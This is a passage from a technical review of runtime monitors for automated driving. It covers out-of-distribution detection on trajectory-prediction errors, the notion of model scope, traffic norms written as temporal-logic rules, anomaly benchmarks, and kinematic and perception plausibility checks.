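| 4 | 1.9 | +1.6 | 1.6 |
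| 5 | 2.1 | +2.4 | 4.0 |
| 6 | 1.8 | +1.2 | 5.2 (alarm) |

The isolated error at step 2 has no lasting effect, and the alarm occurs at the third step of the merge. A higher b would mean fewer false alarms but a longer delay.

This works as long as ordinary errors cluster around one value, but Guo and Su found that they don't. They ran two prediction models, GRIP++ and FQA, on three public data sets, NGSIM (American motorways), nuScenes (Boston and Singapore) and ApolloScape (Beijing). In each case, the errors formed a low cluster and a high cluster, which they call modes. The high mode made up 5.9% of the mixture for GRIP++ on NGSIM and 42.3% for FQA on ApolloScape. If errors of 2 metres are normal at a busy junction, the monitor in the table would raise an alarm soon after the car arrived there. Raising b high enough to prevent this would slow detection on the motorway.

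Their solution, Mode-Aware CUSUM, first estimates the current mode by choosing the cluster more likely to have produced the latest error. It then calculates a threshold for that mode from the spread of the mode's 50 most recent errors, and smooths the threshold to prevent sudden jumps. Finally, it updates a separate sum for that mode, using the mode's own error density as f. Guo and Su infer the mode from the error because the number of cars, their speeds and the look of the scene hardly changed when the mode did. One drawback is that OOD errors also tend to be large, so the method will often assign them to the high mode, where they look less surprising.

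They compared this method with a CUSUM that uses one error distribution throughout, in simulated sequences with four patterns of switching between modes.

| How the mode changes | Delay, single CUSUM (steps) | Delay, Mode-Aware CUSUM (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 12.3 | 11.8 |
| Tends to persist, with occasional switches | 18.7 | 11.2 |
| Follows no set rule | 17.2 | 12.0 |
| Is random at every step | 13.8 | 12.9 |

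The gain is largest, at 40%, when a mode tends to persist, which Guo and Su consider one of the two patterns closest to real driving. The gain is small when the mode never changes. For random switching, they report an improvement of 14.6%, but the delays in their paper imply about 6.5%.

The main results also assume that the engineers know g, the distribution of errors in OOD traffic. In a separate test, the delay was 8.2 steps with this knowledge and 12.4 steps without it. Without it, the method assumes that OOD errors are larger than ordinary ones by a fixed amount. The results then depend again on how the error is expressed, because adding one unit to an error in metres is different from adding one unit to its logarithm.

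False alarms are a bigger obstacle to using such a monitor in a vehicle. Where modes persist, the average time to a false alarm rose from about 1,200 steps to about 2,200. That is still a false alarm in less than four minutes at ten steps per second, or about every 18 minutes at two steps per second, which is far too often for an alarm that can stop the car.

### Errors in sequence, and errors in the past

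In *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026), Guo and Su remove the need to specify g and take the order of the errors into account. They found that the chance of switching between modes ranged from 0.15 per step for cars following one another on motorways to 0.91 in areas full of pedestrians. The sequences 1, 1, 2, 2 and 1, 2, 1, 2 contain the same errors, so a monitor that ignores order cannot distinguish them. The new method groups pairs of consecutive errors into blocks of 50 steps, measures how much the pairs in each block differ from those in the training data, subtracts a small allowance for noise, and adds up what remains as CUSUM does.

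Guo and Su compare methods by AUROC, the probability that a method rates a randomly chosen OOD case as more anomalous than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.50. The new method scored 0.93 on NGSIM, 0.89 on nuScenes and 0.84 on ApolloScape, against 0.88, 0.82 and 0.77 for Mode-Aware CUSUM. Mode-Aware CUSUM had scored 0.93 to 0.95 in its own paper, so these figures depend heavily on the set-up. With the threshold set to catch 95% of the OOD cases, the new method also flagged 24% of ordinary cases on NGSIM and 39% on ApolloScape.

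Guo and Su report that it shortened the delay by 15–35%, for example from 26.9 steps to 17.5. They compared the methods at a matched mean time to false alarm of "about 2" but gave no unit, so it is unclear how often a driver would experience a false alarm. Delays this short are also hard to reconcile with blocks of 50 steps, unless the blocks overlap. When the OOD distribution was unknown, a simpler CUSUM that assumed a fixed shift was just as fast, at 16.4 steps against 16.7.

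The OOD traffic in both papers is artificial. Guo and Su altered recorded paths, within a car's physical limits, to mislead the prediction model. In the 2026 paper, they moved each point by at most one metre, and by half a metre on average, which raised the average prediction error from 1.17 to 2.89 metres. They intend the altered paths to represent hazards such as snow or an emergency vehicle cutting in. But the alterations raise the prediction error, which is what the monitors measure, so the tests give little evidence of how well the monitors detect unfamiliar behaviour that raises the error only slightly or not at all.

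The average error of a three-second forecast can be measured only after those three seconds have passed. *Forecasting the Past* (De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis, 2026) avoids this delay by splitting the path a car has already driven into two halves and training an additional network to predict the second half from the first. The vehicle can check this prediction immediately.

The idea was tested on the Shifts data set, where the OOD recordings come from cities and weather absent from the training data. In this test, these changes had hardly any effect on the size of the additional network's error, which was almost useless for detecting OOD recordings, with an AUROC of 51%. The size of the gradient, which measures how strongly the network's internal values would have to change to fit the observed path, worked better. Its AUROC was 71%, compared with 56.8% for the best earlier method in the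 comparison.

Even the gradient was not a stable indicator. On another data set, Argoverse, De Vita and colleagues removed right turns, left turns or fast driving from the training data and used the removed cases as OOD. The score reached 70–79%, but the results varied more between runs, and the unfamiliar manoeuvres often produced *smaller* gradients than the familiar ones. A rule fixed in advance that large gradients mean OOD would therefore have misclassified many of these cases. De Vita and colleagues suspect that training had not worked properly after they removed so much of the data.

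### Is OOD the right thing to detect?

Guérin and colleagues object to the whole approach. A monitor is there to stop wrong predictions from causing harm, and they argue that unfamiliar input is a poor stand-in for a wrong prediction. They define the *scope* of a model f as the set of inputs on which it is correct:

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)},

where Ω(x) is the true answer. An ideal monitor accepts every input in D_f and rejects everything else, which they call out-of-model-scope detection. Two models trained on the same data can have different scopes, so each needs its own monitor.

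A model's scope can differ from its training distribution in two ways. The model may forecast an unfamiliar merge correctly, in which case an OOD monitor rejects a good prediction. It may also get an unsignalled cut-in wrong even though such cut-ins are common in the training data, in which case an OOD monitor lets the error through.

They also argue that nobody can say exactly where OOD begins. They brightened the photographs in CIFAR10, a standard collection of small images of animals and vehicles, and recorded how often a neural network classified them correctly:

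| Brightness factor | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 (original) | 93.7% |
| 2 | 80.4% |
| 3 | 55.2% |
| 4 | 37.9% |

At factor 2 the images look different, but the network still classifies four out of five correctly. Any cut-off between 1 and 4 is a choice. One fix Guérin and colleagues consider is to call a set of images OOD if accuracy on it falls below a stated level. That definition is clear, but it cannot be used to classify a single image as OOD.

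For their main experiment, they paired each of three collections of small images with nine kinds of OOD data: three collections with other classes, three alterations (brightness, blur and pixelation) and three attacks that modify an image to fool the network. With two network designs, this made 54 settings. They then simulated a *perfect* OOD detector by using the correct label for whether each image was OOD, and counted how many of the network's errors it caught.

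Even on images of new classes, the easiest case, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the errors in most settings. It did worse on altered and attacked images, where it also rejected many correct predictions. The choice of test also affected how real monitors compared. Of six published methods, the one that caught the most errors did not stand out when Guérin and colleagues scored them on OOD detection.

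None of these images shows traffic, and the notion of scope needs adjusting to fit a trajectory model. A forecast in metres is never exactly right, so engineers would have to set a tolerance, such as two metres after three seconds. There may also be no single true answer, because the same approach to a merge can end with either driver giving way. The logical point still applies, because even a perfect OOD detector misses every mistake the model makes in familiar traffic.

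One answer to the objection is to widen the term. Hodge and colleagues count even a traffic sign as OOD if the model failed to learn it because of its training settings. This wider definition covers some of the missed errors but makes them no easier to detect, and OOD then no longer refers only to the training data. A better answer is that a correct prediction in unfamiliar traffic may be luck. The developers have no evidence that the model would get the next such case right, and a safety engineer may want an alarm for that reason alone. Guérin and colleagues themselves recommend including OOD samples when testing how well a monitor catches errors.

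Switching to model scope does not solve the problem of unknown threats. In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), Dang, Delmas and colleagues, including Guérin, judged monitors by the errors they caught and studied how to set the threshold. They combined 24 monitors with nine threats, again on small images. Thresholds worked best when tuned on examples of the threat the monitor would face, which is unrealistic when the threats are unknown. Without such examples, tuning on ordinary data alone generally worked better than adding examples of other threats. Dang and colleagues conclude that published results may be too optimistic, because measures such as AUROC do not require choosing a threshold.

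By this standard, the CUSUM monitors are misnamed. They measure forecast error, which concerns the model's scope, and would not react to unfamiliar traffic that the model forecasts well. They are probably more useful than a detector of unfamiliar traffic for judging whether a vehicle's forecasts are reliable as it drives, but they are much less useful to a developer looking for gaps in the training data.

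### A catalogue of in-distribution situations

Engineers could also try the novelty monitor's catalogue check here, with entries that describe what the training recordings contain. A situation that matched no entry would be OOD. *A Systematic Review of Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues, 2024) describes methods based on expert knowledge and methods based on data as complementary. Such a catalogue would combine the two.

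A written description of the training data would work best for a prediction model whose input is an object list. Experts can list the number of lanes, the types of road user and the ranges of speed and distance that occur in the recordings. If no recording has three lanes merging into one, no entry covers that layout, and developers can use the resulting alarm to decide what to record next. The headway problem also becomes easier to manage, because "between 0.5 and 3 seconds" describes the same drivers whatever the unit. Someone still has to choose the limits, but others can see and challenge them.

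A catalogue entry is either true or false, however, while a distribution also includes how often things happen. An entry for wrong-way drivers is true whether the recordings contain one or ten thousand, although a model is unlikely to learn much from one. Engineers could reduce this problem by counting the matches for each entry in the training data and deleting entries with too few. Combinations are harder to handle because the recordings may contain many merges and many lorries but no merge between two lorries, and the number of combinations grows far faster than experts can write entries.

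Fog is harder still. It affects a camera-based pedestrian detector by changing the contrast and edges in the image, and an object list contains neither. Experts could add an attribute for visibility and an entry that requires at least 200 metres. But fog thickens gradually, so this limit is as arbitrary as a brightness factor of 2, and the detector may fail at greater visibility if headlights are shining into the fog. Fog may also hide other cars from the sensors. Those cars are then missing from the object list, and the situation can match an entry for an empty road.

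The prediction model never receives the camera image, but fog still changes its input, because drivers slow down and change their spacing and the measured positions become less accurate. A catalogue can describe the speeds and gaps, so it may detect fog from how traffic behaves but miss its effect on the camera.

For perception, a definition based on data is more promising. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) proposes recognising difficult cases from the data distribution, without manual specification. The paper studies combinations by adding artificial fog to Lost & Found, a data set of small obstacles on the road. A detector of this kind works on the image itself, so developers do not have to anticipate fog. It still needs a threshold, and developers could not tell from a high score whether the fog, the obstacle or the combination was unfamiliar.

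## Anomalous behaviour and the norm it departs from

Anomalous behaviour departs from a definition of normal behaviour, whereas out-of-distribution traffic is unfamiliar to a particular model, even if it is ordinary to the drivers involved. To identify anomalous behaviour, an engineer first chooses a norm N, which is a test that any recorded piece of driving either passes or fails. Behaviour that fails the test is anomalous relative to N. The test usually has to cover several seconds of driving, because some behaviour, such as swerving, can't be recognised from a single moment.

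Behaviour is normal under a statistical norm if it is frequent enough in a given set of recordings, under a legal norm if it complies with a given set of traffic rules, and under a customary norm if drivers in a given place expect it of one another.

### Frequent, lawful and expected

The three norms often agree, but they can disagree about quite ordinary driving:

| Behaviour | Frequent? | Lawful? | Expected by local drivers? |
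|---|---|---|---|
| Driving at 58 km/h where the limit is 50 and most drivers do the same | Yes | No | Yes |
| Driving at 50 km/h on a clear motorway with a limit of 100 | No | Yes, with a good reason | No |
| Keeping to the edge of the lane in a German motorway jam, to let emergency vehicles through | No | Yes, and compulsory | Yes |
| Driving against the traffic on a motorway | No | No | No |

Sohani, Oh and Wang (2019) observe in *A Data-driven, Falsification-based Model of Human Driver Behavior* that people typically exceed the posted limit by some margin because they give priority to keeping up with the traffic around them. Where speeding is customary, a car that keeps exactly to the limit may surprise the driver behind it.

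The slow car is harder to judge under the law. German law prohibits driving so slowly that it impedes other traffic, but only "without good reason", and a monitor that measures the car's speed cannot detect the driver's reason.

A customary manoeuvre can be rare. German drivers rely on one another to form an emergency lane in traffic jams, but jams make up a small part of all driving, so a model of ordinary motorway traffic may classify the manoeuvre as anomalous. Conversely, cutting in without signalling may be common on a busy road, but the driver in the next lane still doesn't expect it.

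### The safe-distance rule as a formula

Traffic law is usually imprecise because courts must be able to judge cases on incomplete evidence, according to Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*. Temporal logic makes such rules checkable by adding operators such as "always" and "at some point in the last three seconds" to ordinary logic. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, give every rule the same form:

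□(premise ⇒ conclusion).

At every moment, if the premise is true, the conclusion must be true too. Exceptions go into the premise. For example, the German ban on passing on the right does not apply in dense traffic, so the premise requires that traffic is not dense. The law doesn't give a number for "dense", so Esterle and colleagues chose eight or more other vehicles within 20 metres.

German law also requires drivers to keep enough distance to stop safely if the vehicle in front suddenly brakes. In slightly simplified notation, Maierhofer and colleagues write this as

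G(same_lane(k, p) ∧ in_front(p, k) ∧ ¬recent_cut_in(p, k) ⇒ gap(k, p) > d_safe).

G means "always", k is the following vehicle and p is the vehicle in front. The third condition gives the follower three seconds to restore the distance after another car cuts in. The safe distance is

d_safe = v_k²/(2|a_k|) − v_p²/(2|a_p|) + v_k · t_d,

where v is speed, a is the strongest braking the vehicle can achieve and t_d is the follower's reaction time. The formula takes the follower's braking distance, subtracts the front vehicle's braking distance and adds the distance the follower covers before it starts to brake.

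Suppose a car at 30 m/s (108 km/h) is 30 metres behind a car at 25 m/s (90 km/h). Maierhofer and colleagues assume braking of 10 m/s² for the follower, 10.5 m/s² for the car in front and a reaction time of 0.3 seconds. Then

d_safe = 900/20 − 625/21 + 30 · 0.3 = 45 − 29.8 + 9 = 24.2 metres.

The following car complies with the rule, but the gap is shrinking by 5 metres per second. If neither car changes speed, the following car will break the rule in a little over a second.

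A reaction time of 0.3 seconds may suit an automated vehicle, but it is short for a person. Esterle and colleagues use one second, which adds 21 metres to the safe distance. Drivers also have rules of thumb. One in Germany is to keep half the speedometer reading in metres, and *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* describes how its 2024 evaluation used an assumed braking strength that made a formal safety distance roughly match it. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) uses the American recommendation of three seconds. The same 30-metre gap passes only the most lenient test:

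| Norm | Required gap | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Formula, reaction time 0.3 s | 24.2 m | Normal |
| Formula, reaction time 1 s | 45.2 m | Anomalous |
| Half the speedometer reading | 54 m | Anomalous |
| Three seconds | 90 m | Anomalous |

Maierhofer and colleagues wrote their rules for the automated vehicle, whose braking capability is known. A monitor that applies the formula to other cars needs estimates of how strongly they can brake and how quickly their drivers react.

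*Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, by Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, extends such formulas from motorways to junctions with and without traffic lights. *SanDRA* (2025) uses the safe-distance rule to check the decisions of a language model that drives the car, since the model might misinterpret a rule stated in words.

### How often ordinary drivers break the rules

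Maierhofer and colleagues also checked more than 2,500 vehicles in real traffic, mostly from highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. Each recording lasted only several seconds.

| Rule | Vehicles that complied |
|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 62.92% |
| Keep to the speed limits | 77.92% |
| Do not brake abruptly without a reason | 94.93% |
| Do not drive faster than traffic on the left, with exceptions | 99.17% |
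| Do not impede the traffic flow | 99.79% |
| Do not make a U-turn or reverse | 100% |
| All the rules tested | 36.56% |

Almost two in three vehicles broke at least one rule, even though the short reaction time makes the distance rule lenient. The high score for traffic flow is partly due to a loose threshold. With no slower vehicle ahead, a car breaks that rule only if it drives at least 15 m/s (54 km/h) slower than it could. The car driving at 50 km/h on a motorway with a 100 km/h limit would therefore pass.

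Esterle and colleagues found that drivers in recordings of merging traffic broke the distance rule about 8% of the time in the German recordings and 4% in the Chinese ones. In both countries, about a quarter of lane changes left too little distance to the car behind. Only about 1% of the German vehicles and just over 2% of the Chinese ones broke the zipper rule, which has cars from two lanes take turns where one lane ends.

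These rates depend on the formulas as well as on how people drive. Esterle and colleagues found many more distance breaches than an earlier study that used no reaction time, and they warn that a breach rate near 100% would probably indicate an error in the formula. The size of a breach matters too. In the American recordings analysed in *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior*, drivers fell short of the three-second distance by around 10% on average.

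A monitor that raises an alarm at every breach would be useless on a busy road. Suppose it tracks six neighbouring cars, each of which is too close to the car in front 8% of the time. If the breaches are independent, at least one car is in breach 39% of the time (1 − 0.92⁶). Real breaches probably cluster in dense traffic, which would change the figure, but the alarm would still sound too often to signal anything unusual.

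Engineers can reduce the number of alarms by measuring the size of each breach. Some temporal logics assign each rule a margin, which is positive when the driver complies and negative otherwise. With a one-second reaction time, the follower in the example has a margin of 30 − 45.2, or −15.2 metres. The monitor could raise an alarm only when the breach is large, lasts for several seconds or involves a car close to the automated vehicle's path. It could pass other breaches to the planner, which might leave more room around a tailgater.

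### The wrong-way driver

Another option is to reserve alarms for rules that drivers almost never break. None of the vehicles that Maierhofer and colleagues checked made a U-turn or reversed. Their formula detects a U-turn when a vehicle's heading differs from the direction of its lane by more than 90 degrees. A wrong-way driver's heading differs by about 180 degrees, so the same formula would detect wrong-way driving for as long as it lasts.

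An alarm based on this rule would never have gone off in this data set. However, finding no cases among 2,500 vehicles is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about one in 800, and the recordings contain no wrong-way driver to test the alarm on. The alarm would also have to work quickly, because a wrong-way vehicle and oncoming traffic approach each other at their combined speed.

All three norms classify the wrong-way driver as anomalous, but a monitor can still misidentify which drivers are going the wrong way. It needs a map to determine the direction of each lane. If roadworks have moved some traffic to the opposite carriageway and the map is out of date, the monitor may flag drivers who are obeying the signs. If the automated car has itself entered the wrong carriageway, a monitor that uses the car's own heading as its reference will flag the drivers who are going the correct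 way. Developers can prevent this second error by also checking the automated car's direction against the map.

Wrong-way driving is anomalous but not implausible, because it is physically possible. The norms it violates are not enough to determine whether it is also novel or out-of-distribution.

### Norms inferred from driving data

Most driving customs, unlike laws, are unwritten. Sohani and colleagues tried to infer these customs from 556 recorded trips through a junction in Ann Arbor, Michigan. They distinguish traffic rules, which drivers can be cited for breaking, from traffic norms, which are common practices.

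Software took temporal-logic templates with blanks, such as "the speed is always below ν", and searched for the tightest values that fitted the recorded trips. For this template, ν was 25.5 m/s (92 km/h), on a road with a limit of 15.6 m/s (56 km/h). Another template required a car's speed to be above ν if the light had been green for more than τ seconds and the car was more than δ metres from the junction. The fitted minimum speed was higher when the car was farther away or the light had been green for longer. Unlike a speed limit, this norm can therefore detect a car that is surprisingly slow for the circumstances.

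The method has two weaknesses as a way to find customs. Sohani and colleagues excluded no trips for unusual driving, so the fastest driver sets the upper limit at 92 km/h, a speed nobody at that junction expects from other cars. Engineers could ignore the fastest few per cent, but they would have to choose the cutoff. The software also fills in only the templates it receives, so it cannot discover a custom that no expert has thought of.

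The researchers generated driving that broke the inferred norms, then trained neural networks to distinguish it from the real trips. The networks were more than 99% accurate, but the researchers suspected that the task was too easy because the generated driving was too extreme.

### Statistical models and the 2022 benchmark

A statistical model can learn what is frequent without templates. Bogdoll and colleagues describe some methods that reconstruct normal input and others that predict what should come next if everything is normal. In both cases, a large error suggests an anomaly. Trajectory monitors for OOD traffic use similar errors to check whether a given model was trained for the traffic, whereas comparing behaviour with a statistical norm shows whether it is common among drivers. The two checks become the same if engineers use the model's training data as their sample of normal driving.

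Researchers lacked a standard test of unsupervised anomaly detection on recorded urban traffic. *A Benchmark for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Multi-Agent Trajectories* (Wiederer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2022) introduced one based on Argoverse, a large collection of recorded car paths. The methods learned from 205,942 unlabelled recorded sequences. For the test, a person controlled one car with a keyboard in a simulator while the other cars replayed their recorded paths. This produced 80 normal and 80 abnormal sequences, each between 1.7 and 10.1 seconds long.

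Human annotators watched the sequences from above and marked when each type of behaviour began and ended. They used 22 classes:

- The 13 abnormal classes were ghost driver (a wrong-way driver), leaving the road, thwarting a following vehicle, cancelling a turn, turning at the last minute, entering the wrong lane, staggering, pushing another car away, tailgating, swerving left or right, and cutting across aggressively to the left or right.
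- The nine normal classes were driving straight, following, driving side by side, braking, accelerating, turning left or right, and changing lanes to the left or right.

The dataset has 1,412 time steps labelled abnormal and 5,695 labelled normal, at ten steps per second. Another 438 steps, such as transitions between manoeuvres, were excluded. The largest abnormal class, the ghost driver, has 202 steps, which is only about 20 seconds of driving.

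Wiederer and colleagues compared 11 methods, mainly by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when a method ranks abnormal steps above normal ones. Random ranking would score about 20%. The best methods were auto-encoders, neural networks that compress a path into a few numbers, then try to reconstruct it.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Auto-encoder using the car and its neighbours (STGAE) | 59.65% |
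| Auto-encoder using the car alone (Seq2Seq) | 59.21% |
| Auto-encoder using the car, its neighbours and a map (LaneGCN-AE) | 57.19% |
| Best method that measures distance from a learned centre of normal driving | 53.14% |
| Straight line between the start and end of the path | 50.45% |
| Constant speed and direction | 47.19% |

The winning model beat the better of the two simple models by 9.2 percentage points, but information about neighbouring cars added less than half a point. This small gain suggests that wrong-way drivers will be hard to detect, because a car driving smoothly along the wrong carriageway follows a path of ordinary shape, and only the map or the other cars can reveal the error.

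With the threshold set to catch 95% of the abnormal steps, the winner also flagged 76% of the normal ones. At ten steps per second, that is more than seven false alarms per second for each car.

The benchmark also mixes norms. Wiederer and colleagues define abnormal driving as rare, but their classes include breaches of traffic law and of social rules. If drivers in the training recordings often tailgate, a model of frequent behaviour should learn that tailgating is normal, and the benchmark then counts this as an error.

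Real anomalies may be even harder to detect than artificial ones. *VegaEdge* (2023) compared detection on artificially altered motorway paths with detection on real anomalous ones. Error rates over short prediction windows were substantially lower on the artificial paths, probably because their anomalies were more pronounced.

### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

Newer work still seeks to detect anomalies without labels. *Unsupervised Learning for Detection of Rare Driving Scenarios* (2025) explains that fixed thresholds for speed, braking or steering are inadequate in complicated traffic because they can miss a risk that stays below the threshold and exaggerate one that the driver has under control. *An Expert Ensemble for Detecting Anomalous Scenes, Interactions, and Behaviors* (2025) uses three detectors on video from a vehicle, one for unusual scenes, one for unusual relative motion between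 two road users, and one for individual behaviour that departs from its predicted path. It reports better detection than earlier methods. Behaviour remains the less studied part of the field, though, and *Anomalous Decision Discovery using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that most benchmarks for anomalies over time concentrate on objects.

*Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Multi-Agent Trajectory Prediction via Transformer-Based Models* (Lyu, Fu and Bayen, January 2026) shows what a statistical norm can add to a simple safety rule. The study used five-second scenes from an American motorway, each with one car and up to six neighbours. A neural network predicted the second half of each scene from the first. Each scene's score was the largest prediction error for any car at any moment, and an algorithm flagged the scenes with unusual scores.

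It flagged 2,832 scenes. For comparison, Lyu and colleagues used a rule based on time to collision, the time until two vehicles would collide if they continued as they were. They also ran the same type of algorithm on four physical measurements, such as the smallest distance between cars. Of the 2,832 scenes, 388 were flagged by neither alternative. In one of these, a car drifted sideways and the driver behind braked abruptly, but the time to collision never fell below the rule's limit of 1.5 seconds.

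Nobody had labelled the scenes, so it is unknown how many of the 388 a human driver would call abnormal. The scores were also only weakly related to physical danger, so a scene can be statistically unusual without being dangerous. Their strongest correlation with any of five risk measures was 0.31, and their correlation with the shortest time to collision was −0.24.

The engineers also set in advance the share of scenes that the algorithm would label anomalous, using 15% for the main analysis. Lyu and colleagues report that the ranking hardly changed when they varied this share between 10% and 20%. This is weak evidence of reliability, because the setting mainly moves the cut-off along the same ranking. With a preset share, the algorithm would also label some scenes anomalous even if every recording were uneventful.

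### Whether the choice of norm is arbitrary

A critic could object that an engineer can classify almost any driver as anomalous by choosing a strict enough norm. For example, the same behaviour, driving 30 metres behind another car, is normal or anomalous depending on the reaction time the engineer assumes.

But a verdict that depends on a norm need not be arbitrary. Once the engineer has stated the rule and its parameters, anyone with the same recording can recalculate the result. People who disagree with the verdict can then dispute a specific assumption, such as whether 0.3 seconds is a realistic reaction time, and measurements of drivers can help to settle the dispute. The monitor's purpose also limits the choice of norm. A legal norm shows which behaviour other road users are entitled to rely on, a statistical norm helps to forecast what they will probably do, and a customary norm helps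 to identify manoeuvres that they may misunderstand.

The objection still applies in borderline cases, even for legal norms. Esterle and colleagues point out that German law gives traffic on the main carriageway the right of way but also requires drivers to let others in at a zipper merge, without saying that the second rule is an exception to the first. Two competent engineers could therefore derive different formulas from the same law and disagree about whether a driver had broken it, although they would agree about a car driving against the traffic on a motorway.

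A monitor that flags behaviour as anomalous should also report which norm was breached and by how much. For example, it could report that a driver is fifteen metres short of the safe distance, assuming a one-second reaction time, which a planner can use and an engineer can check. The label "anomalous" alone would not distinguish this driver from one going the wrong way down the motorway.

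## Implausible behaviour and knowledge of the world

Drivers can break a norm but not a law of nature. If traffic seems to contradict what people know about the world, either the observation or the supposed knowledge is wrong. If K is a stated body of knowledge, written as a list of statements, then an observation o is implausible relative to K when

K ⊨ ¬o,

which means that o is false in every case in which all of K is true.

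The DLR group's 2026 abstract gives the examples of a car hovering five metres above the ground and a plan to jump over traffic. The hovering car appears in the automated vehicle's description of its surroundings. The vehicle's own planning software produces the jump, so the category is not limited to the behaviour of other road users.

In the highway example by Saxena and colleagues, the novelty monitor could not detect that a car was hovering because the monitor's object model does not include height for cars.

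### How strong the knowledge is

The statements in K can range from laws of physics to rules of thumb, and the weaker ones have more genuine exceptions.

| Kind of knowledge | Example | What can really happen |
|---|---|---|
| Physical law | A car with no support falls | No exceptions, but the sensors may miss the cable it hangs from |
| Vehicle kinematics | A car moves along the line of its body | It can skid sideways |
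| Object permanence | A car does not cease to exist between two camera images | No exceptions, but a lorry can hide it |
| Common sense about road users | A car stands on its wheels | It can lie on its roof after a crash |

The hovering car does not contradict physics at any single moment, because a crash can throw a car into the air and a fall from five metres takes about a second. Physics rules out only a car that stays at that height without support. A monitor that raises an alarm after one frame (one set of sensor readings) therefore relies on the weaker, common-sense assumption that cars stand on the ground.

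Plausibility tests sometimes combine physical limits with comfort limits. *Evaluating Physical Consistency and Plausibility in Generative Scenario Models for Autonomous Driving* (Mammen, Kayatas and Wagner, 2026) proposes three limits for manoeuvres that AI models generate for simulation tests. Total acceleration must not exceed 0.8 times gravity, or about 7.8 m/s², which represents the grip of tyres on dry asphalt. Sideways acceleration must not exceed 3 m/s², for comfort, and must not change faster than 5 m/s³.

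A car that takes a bend with a 40-metre radius at 50 km/h has a sideways acceleration of v²/r, or 4.8 m/s². This exceeds the comfort limit but is well within the tyres' grip, so the manoeuvre is plausible. On ice, taking the same bend at the same speed could be physically impossible, so applying even the friction limit requires knowing the state of the road.

Mammen and colleagues acknowledge that real drivers also exceed the comfort limits, so they compare the share of generated manoeuvres that pass all three tests with the share of recorded manoeuvres that do. This is a sensible way to judge the model as a whole, but it doesn't show whether a particular manoeuvre is possible.

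### A kinematic check from two positions

Many plausibility checks set limits on how hard a vehicle can accelerate and how sharply it can turn. *TPK* (Baden, Abouelazm and colleagues, 2025) uses limits of 8 m/s² for acceleration and 0.3 per metre for curvature, which corresponds to a turning radius of 3.3 metres.

Suppose the object list places a car 100.0 metres along the road, travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h), and 0.1 seconds later places it at 102.5 metres. With a constant acceleration a, the car covers

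d = v·t + ½·a·t² = 1.5 + 0.005·a metres.

Accelerations between −8 and 8 m/s² give distances between 1.46 and 1.54 metres. The reported distance of 2.5 metres would require an acceleration of 200 m/s², about 20 times that of gravity, so the reading is implausible.

However, the permitted range is only 8 centimetres wide, and position measurements can easily be less accurate than that. If the car kept a constant speed but the second measurement was 10 centimetres too far ahead, the implied acceleration would be 20 m/s², and the check would reject a car that was driving normally. Over a full second, the permitted range widens to 11–19 metres, so the 10-centimetre error no longer matters, but a false jump of one metre would also pass and any alarm would come later.

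Baden and colleagues found the same problem in Argoverse 2, a large collection of recorded traffic with ten measurements per second. They counted how many paths broke their limits at one or more steps, in the recordings and in the forecasts of HPTR, a leading prediction model.

| Limit broken | Recorded paths | HPTR forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration | 11.0% | 56.0% |
| Curvature | 23.6% | 42.0% |
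| Either | 27.0% | 88.0% |

Some recorded vehicles appeared to accelerate at up to 202 m/s². The researchers attribute such values to sensor noise and suggest that HPTR learned to reproduce it. A monitor that raised an alarm at every breach would reject more than a quarter of the recorded paths, although real road users had driven or walked all of them.

Their own model avoids such forecasts by predicting accelerations and turns instead of positions. The software restricts these values to the permitted range and then calculates the path from them. None of its forecasts broke the limits, but they were slightly less accurate than those from a version of HPTR trained with the same error measure. The best of six forecasts was off by 0.90 metres on average, compared with 0.82 metres for HPTR.

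A forecast can satisfy both limits and still be physically impossible. At 15 m/s, a curvature of 0.3 per metre requires a sideways acceleration of 15² · 0.3 = 67.5 m/s², nearly nine times what tyres can provide on dry asphalt. The result of zero infeasible forecasts therefore means only that no forecast exceeded the stated limits.

### Checks between frames and between sensors

Some checks use object permanence by testing whether detections persist. In *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (2020), developers set a minimum time T, and the software reports any object that appears or disappears for less than T. If a car "flickers" in this way, the detector has probably made an error. *PerceMon* (2021) gives a formal version of this check, which requires any object detected confidently and far from the edges of the image to have been in the previous frame too.

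The exception for the edges of the image allows for cars that drive into or out of view. But a child who steps out from behind a parked van can appear in the middle of the image, and the rule would treat this as an inconsistency. The child existed a moment earlier, as object permanence requires, but the camera could not see them. A better rule would also exempt objects that emerge from behind something else, which would require the monitor to estimate what each object hides.

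Engineers can write such rules by hand or learn them from data, as *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) describes. The learned rules in *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (2022) found mistakes that a lidar detector made with up to 95% confidence. A check for low confidence alone would have missed them.

Another approach is to compare sensors. In *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* (2024), a monitor compared the object lists from a model vehicle's lidar and stereo camera. When researchers placed a wooden dummy where only the lidar detected it, the monitor reported an inconsistency, but an inconsistency does not show which sensor is wrong. When they placed the dummy outside the vehicle's region of interest, both lists were empty and the monitor reported that they were consistent,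 so agreement between the lists does not rule out the presence of an object.

### Checks on a detected object

The check for a hovering car already exists. Vivekanandan, Maier and Zöllner (2022), in *Plausibility Verification For 3D Object Detectors Using Energy-Based Optimization*, examine cars that a camera-based detector reports. They estimate the ground as a plane and calculate the height of a car's underside as

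height = z − h/2 − g,

where z is the height of the car's centre, h is the height of the car itself and g is the ground level at that point. The penalty is the square of the result. For a car 1.5 metres tall with its centre at 5.75 metres, the underside is 5 metres up and the penalty is 25. An error of 10 centimetres gives a penalty of only 0.01.

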